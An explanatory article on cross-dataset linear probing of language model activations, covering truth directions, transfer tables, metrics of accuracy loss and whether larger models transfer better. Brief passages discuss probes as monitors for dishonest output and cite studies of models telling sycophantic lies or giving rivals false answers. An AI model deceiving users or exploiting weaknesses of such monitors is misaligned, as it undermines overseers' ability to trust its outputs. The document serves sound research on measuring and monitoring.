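# Model scale and the robustness of internal representations to distribution shift: evidence and measurement in cross-dataset probing

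## What are a probe, a learned direction and a distribution shift?

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on those internal numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is true. Probes help researchers find out what information a model's internal states contain, and some hope to use them as monitors that flag false or dishonest output. Both uses require a probe to work on text unlike its training examples. To test this, cross-dataset probing trains a probe on one dataset (the source) and applies it, unchanged, to another (the target). The probe is usually less accurate on the target. The question here is whether accuracy drops less in larger models, meaning those with more parameters (the numbers adjusted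 during training).

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) includes two datasets that illustrate the problem. One has sentences about where cities are, half of them true ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine") and half false ("The city of Baghdad is in China"). The other has sentences that give English meanings for Spanish words, some correct and some incorrect, such as one that translates "silla", which means chair, as "neighbor". A probe trained to sort the city sentences sees no Spanish words in training, but if it has learned something like truth, it should sort the vocabulary sentences too.

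A probe that transfers between the two datasets has not necessarily learned to detect truth, because true sentences in both also tend to be probable text. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, assigns to the sentence. It was 0.85 for the cities and 0.95 for the Spanish words, so a probe that had learned only to recognise likely text would also transfer well. Inserting "not" into every sentence turns the correlations negative, to −0.63 and −0.89. The same probe would do badly on those sentences, so the meaning of a transfer result depends heavily on the choice of target dataset.

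### Where the numbers come from

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is called an activation vector. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers.

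A probe needs one vector per sentence. Most studies of truth take it from the final token, often the full stop, because these models process text from left to right and only the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark supported this choice with an experiment. They ran a model on a true statement, saved its activations, and pasted them one at a time into a run on a false statement. Activations at the end of the statement were among those that moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

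Researchers must also choose which layer to probe. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where the ratio of the separation between true and false statements to the spread within each class was highest. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) computed the same ratio for nine tasks and found that the layer where it peaked varied by task.

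The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, but unlike a thermometer, a probe learns from what it measures. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the set-up as two functions. The model f produces a representation f_l(x) of the input x at layer l, and the probe g maps that representation to a property z. The resulting score depends on g and the probing dataset as well as on f. Belinkov adds that a high score shows a correlation between the representation and the property. It does not show whether the model uses that information to produce its output.

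### Two ways to find a direction

A linear probe takes the dot product of an activation vector h and a weight vector w, adds a constant b to get a score, and classifies the input as "true" when the score is positive. The vector w is the learned direction, and moving an activation along it raises the score fastest. Most papers choose w by one of two methods.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

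p(true | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and training adjusts w and b until the correct labels of the source dataset are as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The classification rule is "true" when p exceeds 0.5, which is the same as w·h + b > 0. Some researchers, Poulis and colleagues among them, subtract the mean activation of the training set first and drop b.

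The difference-of-means probe needs no fitting. With μ⁺ for the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ for that of the false ones, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

and the rule is "true" when θ·h lies above the midpoint of the two projected means, θ·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2. Marks and Tegmark, who use the name "mass-mean probe", centre their data and take σ(θ·h) as the probability. On a training set with equal numbers of true and false statements the centre is the midpoint, so the two versions agree.

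The methods can disagree because activations vary for reasons other than truth. Suppose sentence length also has a direction in activation space that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from length. The tilt helps on the source dataset, but it may do nothing or do harm on a target dataset where length varies differently. The difference of means makes no such correction. Marks and Tegmark add one, based on the covariance of the data, when they test a probe on held-out examples from its source dataset, but not when they test it on other datasets.

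### Scores and the transfer table

Accuracy is the share of examples a probe classifies correctly. With equal numbers of true and false examples, guessing gives 50%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random true example gets a higher score than a random false one, so it depends only on the ranking and not on the cutoff. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but ranks them in reverse.

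The distinction matters more when the data change. If every activation in the target dataset is displaced by the same vector, every score may rise, and the probe will then label everything "true". Accuracy falls to 50%, but AUROC does not change. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognise correct answers to medical exam questions in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For one of the models, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of the text. A misplaced cutoff can therefore cause part of a reported loss of accuracy even when the direction still separates the classes. Subtracting the target dataset's own mean removes a uniform displacement, but it also gives the probe the benefit of unlabelled target data.

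Researchers who test probes on several datasets usually report the results in a transfer table. Each row is a source dataset, each column is a target dataset, and each cell gives the score of the row's probe on the column's data. The diagonal cells give in-distribution accuracy (or AUROC), measured on examples of the source dataset held out from training (20% in Marks and Tegmark). The other cells give transfer accuracy. Some papers, including Marks and Tegmark, swap the axes, so readers need to check the labels to know which dataset the probe was trained on.

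### What changes between datasets

A distribution shift is any systematic difference between the data a probe is trained on and the data it is later applied to. Probing studies mainly examine four kinds.

The mildest shift is usually a change of topic, such as from cities to Spanish words. When Mishra and colleagues trained on seven medical specialties and tested on eight others, average AUROC fell by only about 0.03.

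A change in sentence form can hurt a probe's performance far more, even when the topic stays the same. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated city statements was close to 0.

A new task changes what the model has to work out. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France") and arithmetic. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) shifts the task from statements of fact to lies told to please a user. Its probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth, from definitions to ethics, but did little better than chance on these lies.

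Surface noise makes text unusual without changing its meaning. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged clauses into Yoda's word order, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the label.

Two real datasets seldom differ in just one of these ways, and a single cross-dataset score cannot separate the effects. Mishra and colleagues tried to separate them by rewriting the same 500 exam questions as textbook prose, patient language, clinical notes and casual chat. A probe trained on the textbook versions lost about 0.10 AUROC on the other three styles. On clinical notes, the hardest style, the difference-of-means probe beat logistic regression by 0.07 on average, which is consistent with the concern about tilted directions. Moving the textbook probe to two other exam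 collections lowered AUROC by 0.12 and 0.21. Rewriting 100 of the target questions in the source format left AUROC at 0.559, compared with 0.561 before, so question format did not explain the larger loss. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how the exam writers composed the wrong answers, though they did not test this directly.

### Two claims in the word "robust"

"Robust" can mean that a probe trained on the source dataset still works on the target dataset. To test this, researchers fix the probe's weights after training and test this frozen probe on the target. "Robust" can also mean that the model's representations still separate the two classes in the target dataset. To measure this separability, researchers train a new probe on the target dataset and test this retrained probe on held-out target examples.

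Haller and colleagues argue that the transfer of a frozen probe shows how useful probes are, not how general the model's knowledge is, so they train and test on the altered text. This is slightly overstated, because a frozen probe that succeeds does show that the target classes are separable along a direction that the source data could reveal. If the probe fails, the classes may still be separable. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on counting over two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on counting over five, while a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. The gap can also be modest. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a frozen probe for the direction of cause and effect scored 0.844 and 0.913 on two parts of a new benchmark, compared with 0.981 and 0.988 for probes trained on that benchmark.

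A toy example with two-dimensional activations shows how the claims come apart. Let the first coordinate record truth in general. Let the second record truth too, but with its sign reversed in negated sentences. Place the clusters as follows:

- true affirmative statements at (1, 3), false ones at (−1, −3);
- true negated statements at (1, −3), false ones at (−1, 3).

The difference of means on affirmative statements is θ = (2, 6). Applied to a true negated statement, it gives 2·1 + 6·(−3) = −16, and to a false one +16, so the frozen probe gets every negated statement wrong. A probe retrained on the negated statements finds (2, −6) and gets them all right, with scores of +20 and −20. Training on both kinds together cancels the second coordinate and yields (2, 0), which works everywhere. With tight clusters, the transfer table in AUROC is:

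| Source | Target: affirmative | Target: negated |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1 | 0 |
| Negated | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Now let the general coordinate have size g and the sign-reversing one size q. The frozen affirmative probe gives a true negated statement the score 2(g² − q²). It labels negated statements correctly if g is larger than q, does no better than chance if g and q are equal, and reverses the labels if q is larger. Retrained probes separate the clusters perfectly in all three cases.

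Real models look much like this. Bürger and colleagues modelled activations using a general truth direction and a second direction that reverses under negation. Used alone, the second direction had an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues then measured both directions across layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 0.10. The two were about equal at layer 12, and the general direction accounted for more in deeper layers. Probes trained on affirmative city statements reversed the labels of negated ones in the early layers but began to classify them correctly in the middle layers.

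The bottom row of the toy table also has a counterpart in Ying and colleagues' data. In one of their datasets, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against the request and counts as the lie. A probe trained on that dataset alone had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of truth, but a single probe trained on all the domains did well on each one. Poor transfer between two datasets therefore does not show that a model lacks a shared direction, because the source data may not distinguish that direction from others.

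Model size could affect either kind of robustness. If larger models had a larger g relative to q, frozen probes would transfer better in them, but retrained probes could score the same at every size. Marks and Tegmark report that frozen probes do transfer better in larger models of the LLaMA-2 family.

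## How is the loss of accuracy measured when a probe is moved to another dataset?

Whether probes transfer better in a larger model can depend on how researchers calculate the loss of accuracy. In an invented example, a probe on a small model has an accuracy of 0.70 on its source dataset and 0.62 on the target dataset, while a probe on a large model goes from 0.98 to 0.85. Half the statements in each dataset are true, so guessing gives 0.50.

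Let a be the in-distribution accuracy, t the transfer accuracy and c the accuracy of guessing. Four simple measures of the loss are:

| Measure | Formula | Small model (invented) | Large model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | a − t | 8 points | 13 points |
| Relative drop | (a − t) / a | 11% | 13% |
| Chance-corrected drop | (a − t) / (a − c) | 40% | 27% |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − t) / (1 − a) | 1.3 | 7.5 |

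Three of these measures suggest that the small model is more robust. Only the chance-corrected drop favours the large one.

### What each measure assumes

The absolute drop counts every point of accuracy equally, so it suits a user for whom every mistake is equally bad. Over 1,000 statements, a drop of 8 points means 80 more mistakes, whatever the starting accuracy. The absolute drop is less suitable for measuring how much of a probe's skill survives. Eight points is two fifths of the small-model probe's margin over guessing, but would be only a sixth of the large-model probe's.

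The relative drop is the loss in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy. This makes sense if guessing scores 0, but here guessing scores 0.50. A probe that loses all its skill therefore shows a relative drop of 29% if it started at 0.70 and 49% if it started at 0.98, so complete failure looks milder in the weaker model. The problem almost disappears in tasks with hundreds of classes, where guessing scores close to 0. Readers need to check whether a reported "drop of 15%" is relative or absolute. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), the hardest background pairing lowered the mean accuracy of 18 image classifiers from 49.8% to 42.4%, which is 7.4 percentage points or 15% of the starting level.

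The chance-corrected drop has a concrete interpretation. Suppose that moving the probe replaces a random fraction f of its answers with coin flips and leaves the rest alone. Then

t = (1 − f)·a + f·c, and so f = (a − t) / (a − c).

In the invented example, replacing 40% of the small model's answers and 27% of the large model's with coin flips would produce the observed drops in accuracy. The measure compares the models fairly to the extent that transfer has the same effect as replacing some answers with coin flips.

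The ratio of error rates measures how many times more often the probe fails on the new dataset than on its in-distribution test. Someone who expected 2 errors in 100 and gets 15 has good reason to care about the factor of 7.5. But the ratio depends on very few examples when the probe's source accuracy is near 1.0. With 200 held-out source examples, an accuracy of 0.98 means 4 errors. One fewer error would raise the ratio to 10 and one more would lower it to 6, while the chance-corrected drop would stay between 26% and 28%.

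All four measures leave out how accurate the probe is on the target dataset, which is often what a user wants to know. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives an example in which one classifier's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and another's from 0.90 to 0.76. The first classifier's drop is much smaller, but it is still less accurate than the second after the shift. Papers should therefore report t alongside any measure of loss.

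### Floor effects

A probe that starts near chance can't lose much accuracy before it reaches chance. If it goes from 0.52 to 0.50, its absolute drop is only 2 points, but it no longer does better than chance. This floor effect matters when comparing model sizes because probes on small models often start near chance.

The problem arose in *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026), which benchmarked eight image models on pathology, using linear probes on their outputs to classify images of tissue. The overall ranking included a stability score, defined as the probe's transfer AUROC divided by its in-distribution AUROC. On four pairs of datasets, the definition of the positive class changed along with the images, and transfer AUROC was close to 0.5 for every model. The stability score was therefore roughly 0.5 divided by the in-distribution AUROC, which gave higher scores to models that performed worse in-distribution.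 UNI, a pathology model with an in-distribution AUROC of 0.954, came last in the overall ranking when its probe had all the training labels. CLIP, a general image model that came last in-distribution on five of the six datasets, placed fourth.

Koyun then moved probes between five hospitals that had labelled the same kind of tumour in the same way. Mean transfer AUROC was between 0.885 and 0.996, and CLIP ranked among the bottom three. So a ratio to the raw starting score is most misleading when transfer is poor everywhere. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores before taking the ratio would have given every model a value near 0 on the four difficult pairs.

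Low starting accuracy does not always produce a small absolute drop. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that the more accurate classifiers lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, so the drop shrank by about 0.7 and 0.1 points. The floor effect is a bias to check for when some of the models are close to guessing.

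One remedy is to exclude such models. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained transformers of five sizes, from 3,300 to 794,000 parameters, and excluded the smallest from comparisons under distribution shift because it had not reliably learned the quantities the probes were meant to read. Haller and colleagues also excluded a 1-billion-parameter model. Excluding models prevents misleading comparisons but narrows the range of sizes over which a trend could appear.

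Guessing is not always the right floor either. Garg's proposal is to compute

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is what a simple description of the input already predicts and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. The distance between them is called the headroom. For the true and false statements of Marks and Tegmark, Garg set the floor with a classifier that sees only short sequences of letters and words. Within most datasets this classifier was near chance. On two datasets of number comparisons it reached 0.97 to 0.99, because the wording of the numbers gives the answer away. A probe that scores 0.99 there has shown almost nothing beyond the text, although the chance-corrected formula would credit it with 49 points of skill.

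The text classifier fails to transfer. When trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49. The published probes scored 0.97, which closes 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and the ceiling, if the ceiling is 1. A drop from 0.99 to 0.97 would look trivial on every measure in the table except the ratio of errors, but the evidence behind the 0.97 is much stronger.

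### Ceiling effects

Probes that all score close to 1.0 on one dataset can perform very differently on another. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes for detecting risk had AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999 on their source data. When the probes were applied unchanged to a target set of matched pairs, their AUROCs ranged from 0.701 to 0.860. The spread grew from 0.003 to 0.159, and nobody could have predicted from the source scores which probes' AUROCs would fall most.

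A standard model of classification explains why AUROC is compressed near 1. Suppose the scores of true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width, with means d′ standard deviations apart. Then AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Increasing the separation from 1 to 2 standard deviations raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.92, but increasing it from 4 to 5 raises AUROC only from 0.998 to just under 1.000. A large model may therefore separate the classes much more widely than a small model but have almost the same AUROC in-distribution, and the difference may then appear under a shift.

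The formula also works in reverse, d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC), and gives a scale with no upper limit. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), researchers moved probes from one model to another and reported the share of d′ that each probe kept, relative to a probe trained on the new model. The same idea can compare a source dataset with a target dataset:

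share kept = Φ⁻¹(t) / Φ⁻¹(a).

If the invented scores are AUROCs, the small model's probe keeps 58% of its separation and the large model's probe keeps 50%. The percentages are the same if the scores are accuracies and the cutoff is always midway between the classes. Like the chance-corrected drop, this measure corrects for the starting level, but it favours the small model.

The two corrections disagree because they assume different things about how transfer lowers accuracy. If transfer turns some answers into coin flips, the chance-corrected drop gives the fraction of answers affected. If transfer instead rotates the direction that separates the classes by an angle θ, and the classes are round clusters whose distance apart stays the same, the share kept equals cos θ. Under this second assumption, the direction rotated by about 54° in the small model and 60° in the large one. Real activations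 need not fit either assumption, so a claim about model size is safer when it holds under both measures.

The ceiling can also change. Garg's transformers estimated an effect from the results of several simulated studies, and the probes read out the total weight the studies deserved. A shift in the data lowered the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) in the largest model from 0.64 to 0.40. Because the data were simulated, Garg could calculate the best R² achievable from the input, which fell from 0.82 to 0.47. As a share of the headroom, the probe's performance rose from 78% to 82%. Researchers cannot calculate this ceiling for ordinary text, but they can estimate it by retraining a probe on the target dataset. The target drop, which subtracts t from the retrained probe's accuracy, relies on that estimate.

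### A misplaced cutoff or a wrong direction

A frozen linear probe consists of a direction and a cutoff, and a dataset shift can spoil either. To separate the two, researchers can keep the direction and choose a new cutoff with some labelled target examples. If t* is the accuracy with the new cutoff, then

a − t = (t* − t) + (a − t*).

The term t* − t is the loss from the misplaced cutoff. The term a − t* is the loss that a better cutoff cannot remove, either because the direction is wrong or because the target classes are harder to separate. In the invented example, suppose a new cutoff raises the accuracy of the large model's probe from 0.85 to 0.95 and that of the small model's probe from 0.62 to 0.63. The remaining drops are 3 and 7 points, so the large model now has the smaller absolute drop.

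*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports cutoff losses of this size for probes that read from a video-language model whether it has seen enough of a video. In seven of twelve tests, only 13% to 29% of the target examples were positive, but the old cutoff labelled almost every example positive. Accuracy was on average 0.23 below what the best cutoff would have given. Choosing a new cutoff with eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap without changing the probe's direction. The method of choosing the cutoff also mattered. On one test, a rule that balanced the two kinds of error reached an accuracy of 0.70 with the same eight labels, while a rule that adjusted the predicted probabilities reached 0.86.

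An average over many pairs of datasets can hide large losses on some of them. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, trained a probe for rule violations in each of 20 regulatory domains and tested it in the other 19. Mean AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, and mean accuracy with the training domain's cutoff fell only from 0.903 to 0.880. In the worst cases, though, accuracy was 0.556, close to chance. A cutoff that gave a 5% false alarm rate in the training domain gave a median of 7% in other domains, but more than 25% in the worst twentieth of pairs.

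Even on a single dataset, the procedure for setting the cutoff can change the result. *Did you lie?* (2026) replicated an earlier lie detector and found that the released code set the cutoff from individual token scores, whereas the original paper described using the average score of each response. Setting the cutoff as described reduced the share of lies detected on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

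Resetting the cutoff does not fix every probe. In *The Entanglement Wall*, error on the matched pairs was still between 0.229 and 0.329 after researchers reset the cutoff with labelled pairs from the target set. AUROC does not depend on the cutoff, so its fall had already suggested that a new cutoff would not be enough. A poorly placed cutoff and weaker separation between the classes can also occur together. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) compares ways of training a probe to recognise whether a question can be answered from the text. Better cutoffs removed much of the gap between the training methods, but one method stayed ahead in all 8 comparisons, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 6 of them.

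Probes that predict a number instead of a class have an equivalent problem with scale. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), probes moved between images drawn in two styles had an R² of −58.8, so by that measure they did far worse than predicting the average every time. But the correlation between predictions and true values was 0.38 in one direction of transfer and 0.53 in the other, so the predictions were in roughly the right order but on the wrong scale.

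### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

When AUROC falls below 0.5, the direction that separates the classes in the target dataset points partly opposite to the learned direction. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses a probe trained to tell shapes apart in red images and tested on blue ones, with the cutoff midway between the blue classes. The distance between the blue classes along the learned direction is proportional to α, the alignment of the red and blue shape directions. When α is 1, red and blue images share the same shape direction. When it is 0, the probe performs at chance, and when it is negative, the probe gets the shapes the wrong way round.

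Swapping the labels turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so a very low AUROC is evidence that the probe is picking up a strong signal for something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes models that answer allies truthfully and give rivals the opposite answer. In the ally examples, the true answer is always the answer to give. A truth probe trained only on these examples had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival examples. The same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 there when scored as a detector of the answer to give. A probe trained on both kinds of example reached 1.000 for truth, so the model had not lost the information.

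The chance-corrected drop exceeds 100% when a probe's AUROC falls below 0.5 on the target dataset, which makes the reversal visible. Averaging AUROC across target datasets hides it, because a probe that scores 1 on one dataset and 0 on another has a mean of 0.5, the same as a probe that has learned nothing.

Researchers should interpret moderately low AUROCs more cautiously, comparing them with the scores of random directions before concluding that a concept is inverted. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a transferred probe had AUROCs of 0.22 and 0.18 at two layers, but arbitrary directions in the same activation space often scored as far from 0.5. The classes in that study differed so much that probes trained on them directly scored 0.96 or more, and when two groups lie far apart, many directions rank one above the other by chance.

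### The share of the margin that survives

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026) reports transfer as the share of a probe's margin that remains when the probe is tested on another dataset. The probes read a model's activations at the end of a question and predict whether its answer will be correct. Kazei trained a probe on each of three collections of factual questions (ConfabQA, PopQA and TriviaQA) and tested it on the other two without retraining.

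The models answered most of the questions incorrectly, so a rule that always predicts "wrong" can score well. Kazei therefore subtracted the share of the majority class in the test dataset, m, from every accuracy. For example, a Llama probe trained on ConfabQA had an accuracy of 79.8% on PopQA, which is 7.5 percentage points below the 87.3% that always predicting "wrong" would have scored.

Retention is the average margin over the six transfers divided by the average margin over the three within-dataset tests:

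retention = mean(t − m_target) / mean(a − m_source).

| Model | Margin within a dataset | Margin after transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 points | +15.2 points | 81% |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 points | −7.0 points | −54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 points | −1.2 points | −14% |

With balanced classes, retention for a single probe is 1 minus the chance-corrected drop, so it would be 60% for the invented small model and 73% for the large one. Negative retention means the transferred probes did worse on average than the majority rule.

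Llama, the largest of the three models, retained the most accuracy, but this is weak evidence that size helps, because the models come from different families and Gemma retained less than the smaller Qwen. Kazei suspects that Llama did best because it was trained to refuse questions it would get wrong, which is plausible but untested. The probes also kept the cutoff and scaling of the source dataset, so accuracy alone doesn't show why Gemma scored only 38.3% on PopQA, where always predicting the more common class scores 80.2%. The cause could be a misplaced cutoff, a wrong direction or both.

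Retention also becomes less stable as the starting margin shrinks, because any error in the margin after transfer is divided by a smaller number. A 3-point error in the margin after transfer changes retention by 16 percentage points for Llama and 34 for Qwen, and would change it by 150 for a probe with a starting margin of 2 points. The starting margin also has an error, and if it could plausibly be zero, the ratio has no useful meaning.

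When Kazei shuffled the labels and picked the best layer, noise alone let probes beat a text-based baseline by 0.6 points on average, and by at least 1.3 points in one case in twenty. The table reports a different margin, but this result suggests that Qwen's −1.2 points may not differ from zero. Kazei similarly describes Qwen's probe as almost flat both before and after the move. So the −14% is not evidence that Qwen's probes reversed.

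How a paper averages such ratios can matter as much as the ratios themselves. Take two invented cases, one where the margin goes from 30 points to 24 (80% retained) and one where it goes from 2 points to −1 (−50% retained). The mean of the ratios is 15%. The ratio of the means is 23/32, or 72%. With W for each starting margin and T for the margin after transfer, the reason is that

ΣT / ΣW = Σ (W / ΣW)·(T / W).

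The ratio of means averages the individual ratios, weighting each case by its starting margin. The mean of ratios gives the nearly useless probe in the second case as much influence as the good one. Kazei used the ratio of means, which is the better choice when some margins are small.

However, it does not protect against a few very large losses. Both of Gemma's failures were on PopQA, at 42 and 33 points below the majority rule. Gemma's other four transfers beat the majority rule by an average of 8.3 points, which is 63% of its within-dataset margin. The −54% thus depends on a single target dataset, and only the individual cells of the transfer table show this.

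## How can a harder dataset be told apart from a probe that fails to transfer?

A probe can lose accuracy on a new dataset because the direction it learned does not work there, or because no probe could do well there. For example, if a model never learned which river runs through a small town, no probe can use its activations to judge statements about that river. Comparing transfer accuracy with accuracy on the source dataset does not separate the two causes.

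### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the causes with one more measurement, the score of a model trained and tested on the target dataset. They studied whole language models, but the definitions apply equally to probes. SS is the score when both training and test examples come from the source, ST is the score after training on the source and testing on the target, and TT is the score when both come from the target. For a probe, these are the in-distribution accuracy, the transfer accuracy and the accuracy of a retrained probe. Then

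source drop = SS − ST,
target drop = TT − ST,
in-domain difference = SS − TT,

and therefore

source drop = target drop + in-domain difference.

The in-domain difference compares how well a model does on each dataset after training on that same dataset. Because this involves no transfer, a positive value suggests that the target is harder.

Calderon and colleagues illustrate the possible combinations with three imaginary datasets, A, B and C. A model trained and tested on the same dataset scores 90 on A, 80 on B and 70 on C.

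| Scenario | Move | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | In-domain difference | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | A to B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Observed | A to C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| Unobserved | C to A | 70 | 90 | 85 | −15 | −20 | 5 |
| No Challenge | C to B | 70 | 80 | 85 | −15 | −10 | −5 |

The first two moves have the same source drop, but training on B would have raised the model's score on B by 5 points, while training on C would have lowered its score on C by 5 points. In the Unobserved scenario, the score rises by 15 points after the move, which hides the further 5 points that training on A would have added.

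The target drop is negative when a model trained on the source does better on the target than a model trained on the target itself. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elementary maths and tested on graduate problems. It may solve the few easy questions in the graduate set, while a model trained on that set may fail to learn even the basics because the problems are too hard. Noise can also make the target drop negative. With probes, a negative value may mean that the probe retrained on the target had too few examples or bad labels, in which case TT understates what the activations contain.

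### How much of the drop is difficulty?

Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts across 21 models and seven tasks, from classifying sentiment to writing titles for product reviews. Each task had five or six domains, such as reviews of books, software and airlines, with equal amounts of training data, so every domain could serve as source or target. They fine-tuned the smaller models, which changed their weights. For the larger models, they instead put a few worked examples in the prompt and counted the domain of those examples as the source.

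GPT-3.5's results are the clearest example of a harder dataset. When the model identified which aspects of a product a review praises or criticises, its worst source drop was 37.0 points and its worst target drop was 2.4. At least 34.6 of the 37.0 points therefore came from the target domain being harder.

For fine-tuned models, the in-domain difference explained at least 75% of the variance in the source drop in five of the seven tasks. Part of this is arithmetic, because the source drop includes the in-domain difference. Models can also transfer badly even when the explained variance is high. If the target drop were exactly 10 points for every shift from source to target, the in-domain difference would explain all of the variance in the source drop.

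A separate test by Calderon and colleagues avoids this circularity. They measured how much word frequencies differed between domains, a quantity that appears in neither formula. In fine-tuned models, this difference correlated more strongly with the target drop than with the source drop in six of the seven tasks. The gap was wide for sentiment (0.73 against 0.43), but in four tasks even the correlation with the target drop was below 0.2. These results modestly support treating the target drop as the better measure of a shift's effect.

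Difficulty was not always the main cause of the drop. On the product-aspect task, the two largest fine-tuned classifiers lost 22 and 24 points on average, and the in-domain difference explained only 27% of the variance in the source drop across the fine-tuned models.

The average drop across a full transfer table needs no correction for difficulty, because differences in in-domain scores cancel when every dataset serves equally often as source and target. For example, if the difference between A and B adds 10 to the drop from A to B, it adds −10 to the drop from B to A. The average source drop therefore equals the average target drop. The differences do not generally cancel when a study picks only hard targets or when it averages ratios such as the relative drop.

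When researchers can test only a few pairs, the target drop is usually the steadier measure. If sources and targets come independently from the same pool of datasets,

Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2·[Cov(ST, TT) − Cov(ST, SS)].

The target drop therefore varies less than the source drop whenever transfer scores follow the target's difficulty more closely than the source's. Calderon and colleagues found this lower variance in all seven tasks. For fine-tuned models judging whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation was 1.3 points for the target drop and 3.1 for the source drop.

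### An early result on model size

Calderon and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models of different sizes within the same family. Larger models scored higher both within and across domains and generally had smaller drops, most clearly in classification. The scores of RoBERTa, a text model released in 2019, show how much the choice of measure matters. Each cell gives the drop in points for the 125-million-parameter version, then the 355-million-parameter version.

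| Task | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.5 → 3.0 | 14.2 → 13.9 | 19.2 → 19.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2.6 → 1.5 | 6.5 → 4.8 | 5.0 → 2.9 |
| Question answering | 0.9 → 0.3 | 6.3 → 6.0 | 5.0 → 2.5 |

On question answering, the worst source drop hardly changed as models grew, but the worst target drop halved. Reporting only the source drop would have shown almost no effect of size. On sentiment, the worst target drop did not improve at all. The trend was not smooth in other families either. In DeBERTa, a similar family, the average drop on question answering fell from 1.1 points at 70 million parameters to 0.2 at 184 million, then rose to 0.4 at 435 million.

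These results are mainly of historical interest for probing, because the largest fine-tuned model had 737 million parameters and fine-tuning can change a model's representations, while probing does not. Calderon and colleagues also tested Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters with examples in the prompt. Performance drops seemed to shrink as the models got larger, but the largest model did unexpectedly badly on two tasks, and they describe the results as inconclusive.

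### Difficulty depends on the model

Take again the invented small model, whose probe goes from 0.70 to 0.62, and the large one, whose probe goes from 0.98 to 0.85. Suppose that probes retrained on the target dataset reach 0.64 in the small model and 0.97 in the large one. The loss can now be measured against this target ceiling, with guessing at 0.50:

chance-corrected loss = (TT − ST) / (TT − 0.50).

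| Measure | Small model (invented) | Large model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Source drop | 8 points | 13 points |
| In-domain difference | 6 points | 1 point |
| Target drop | 2 points | 12 points |
| Chance-corrected loss against the target ceiling | 14% | 26% |

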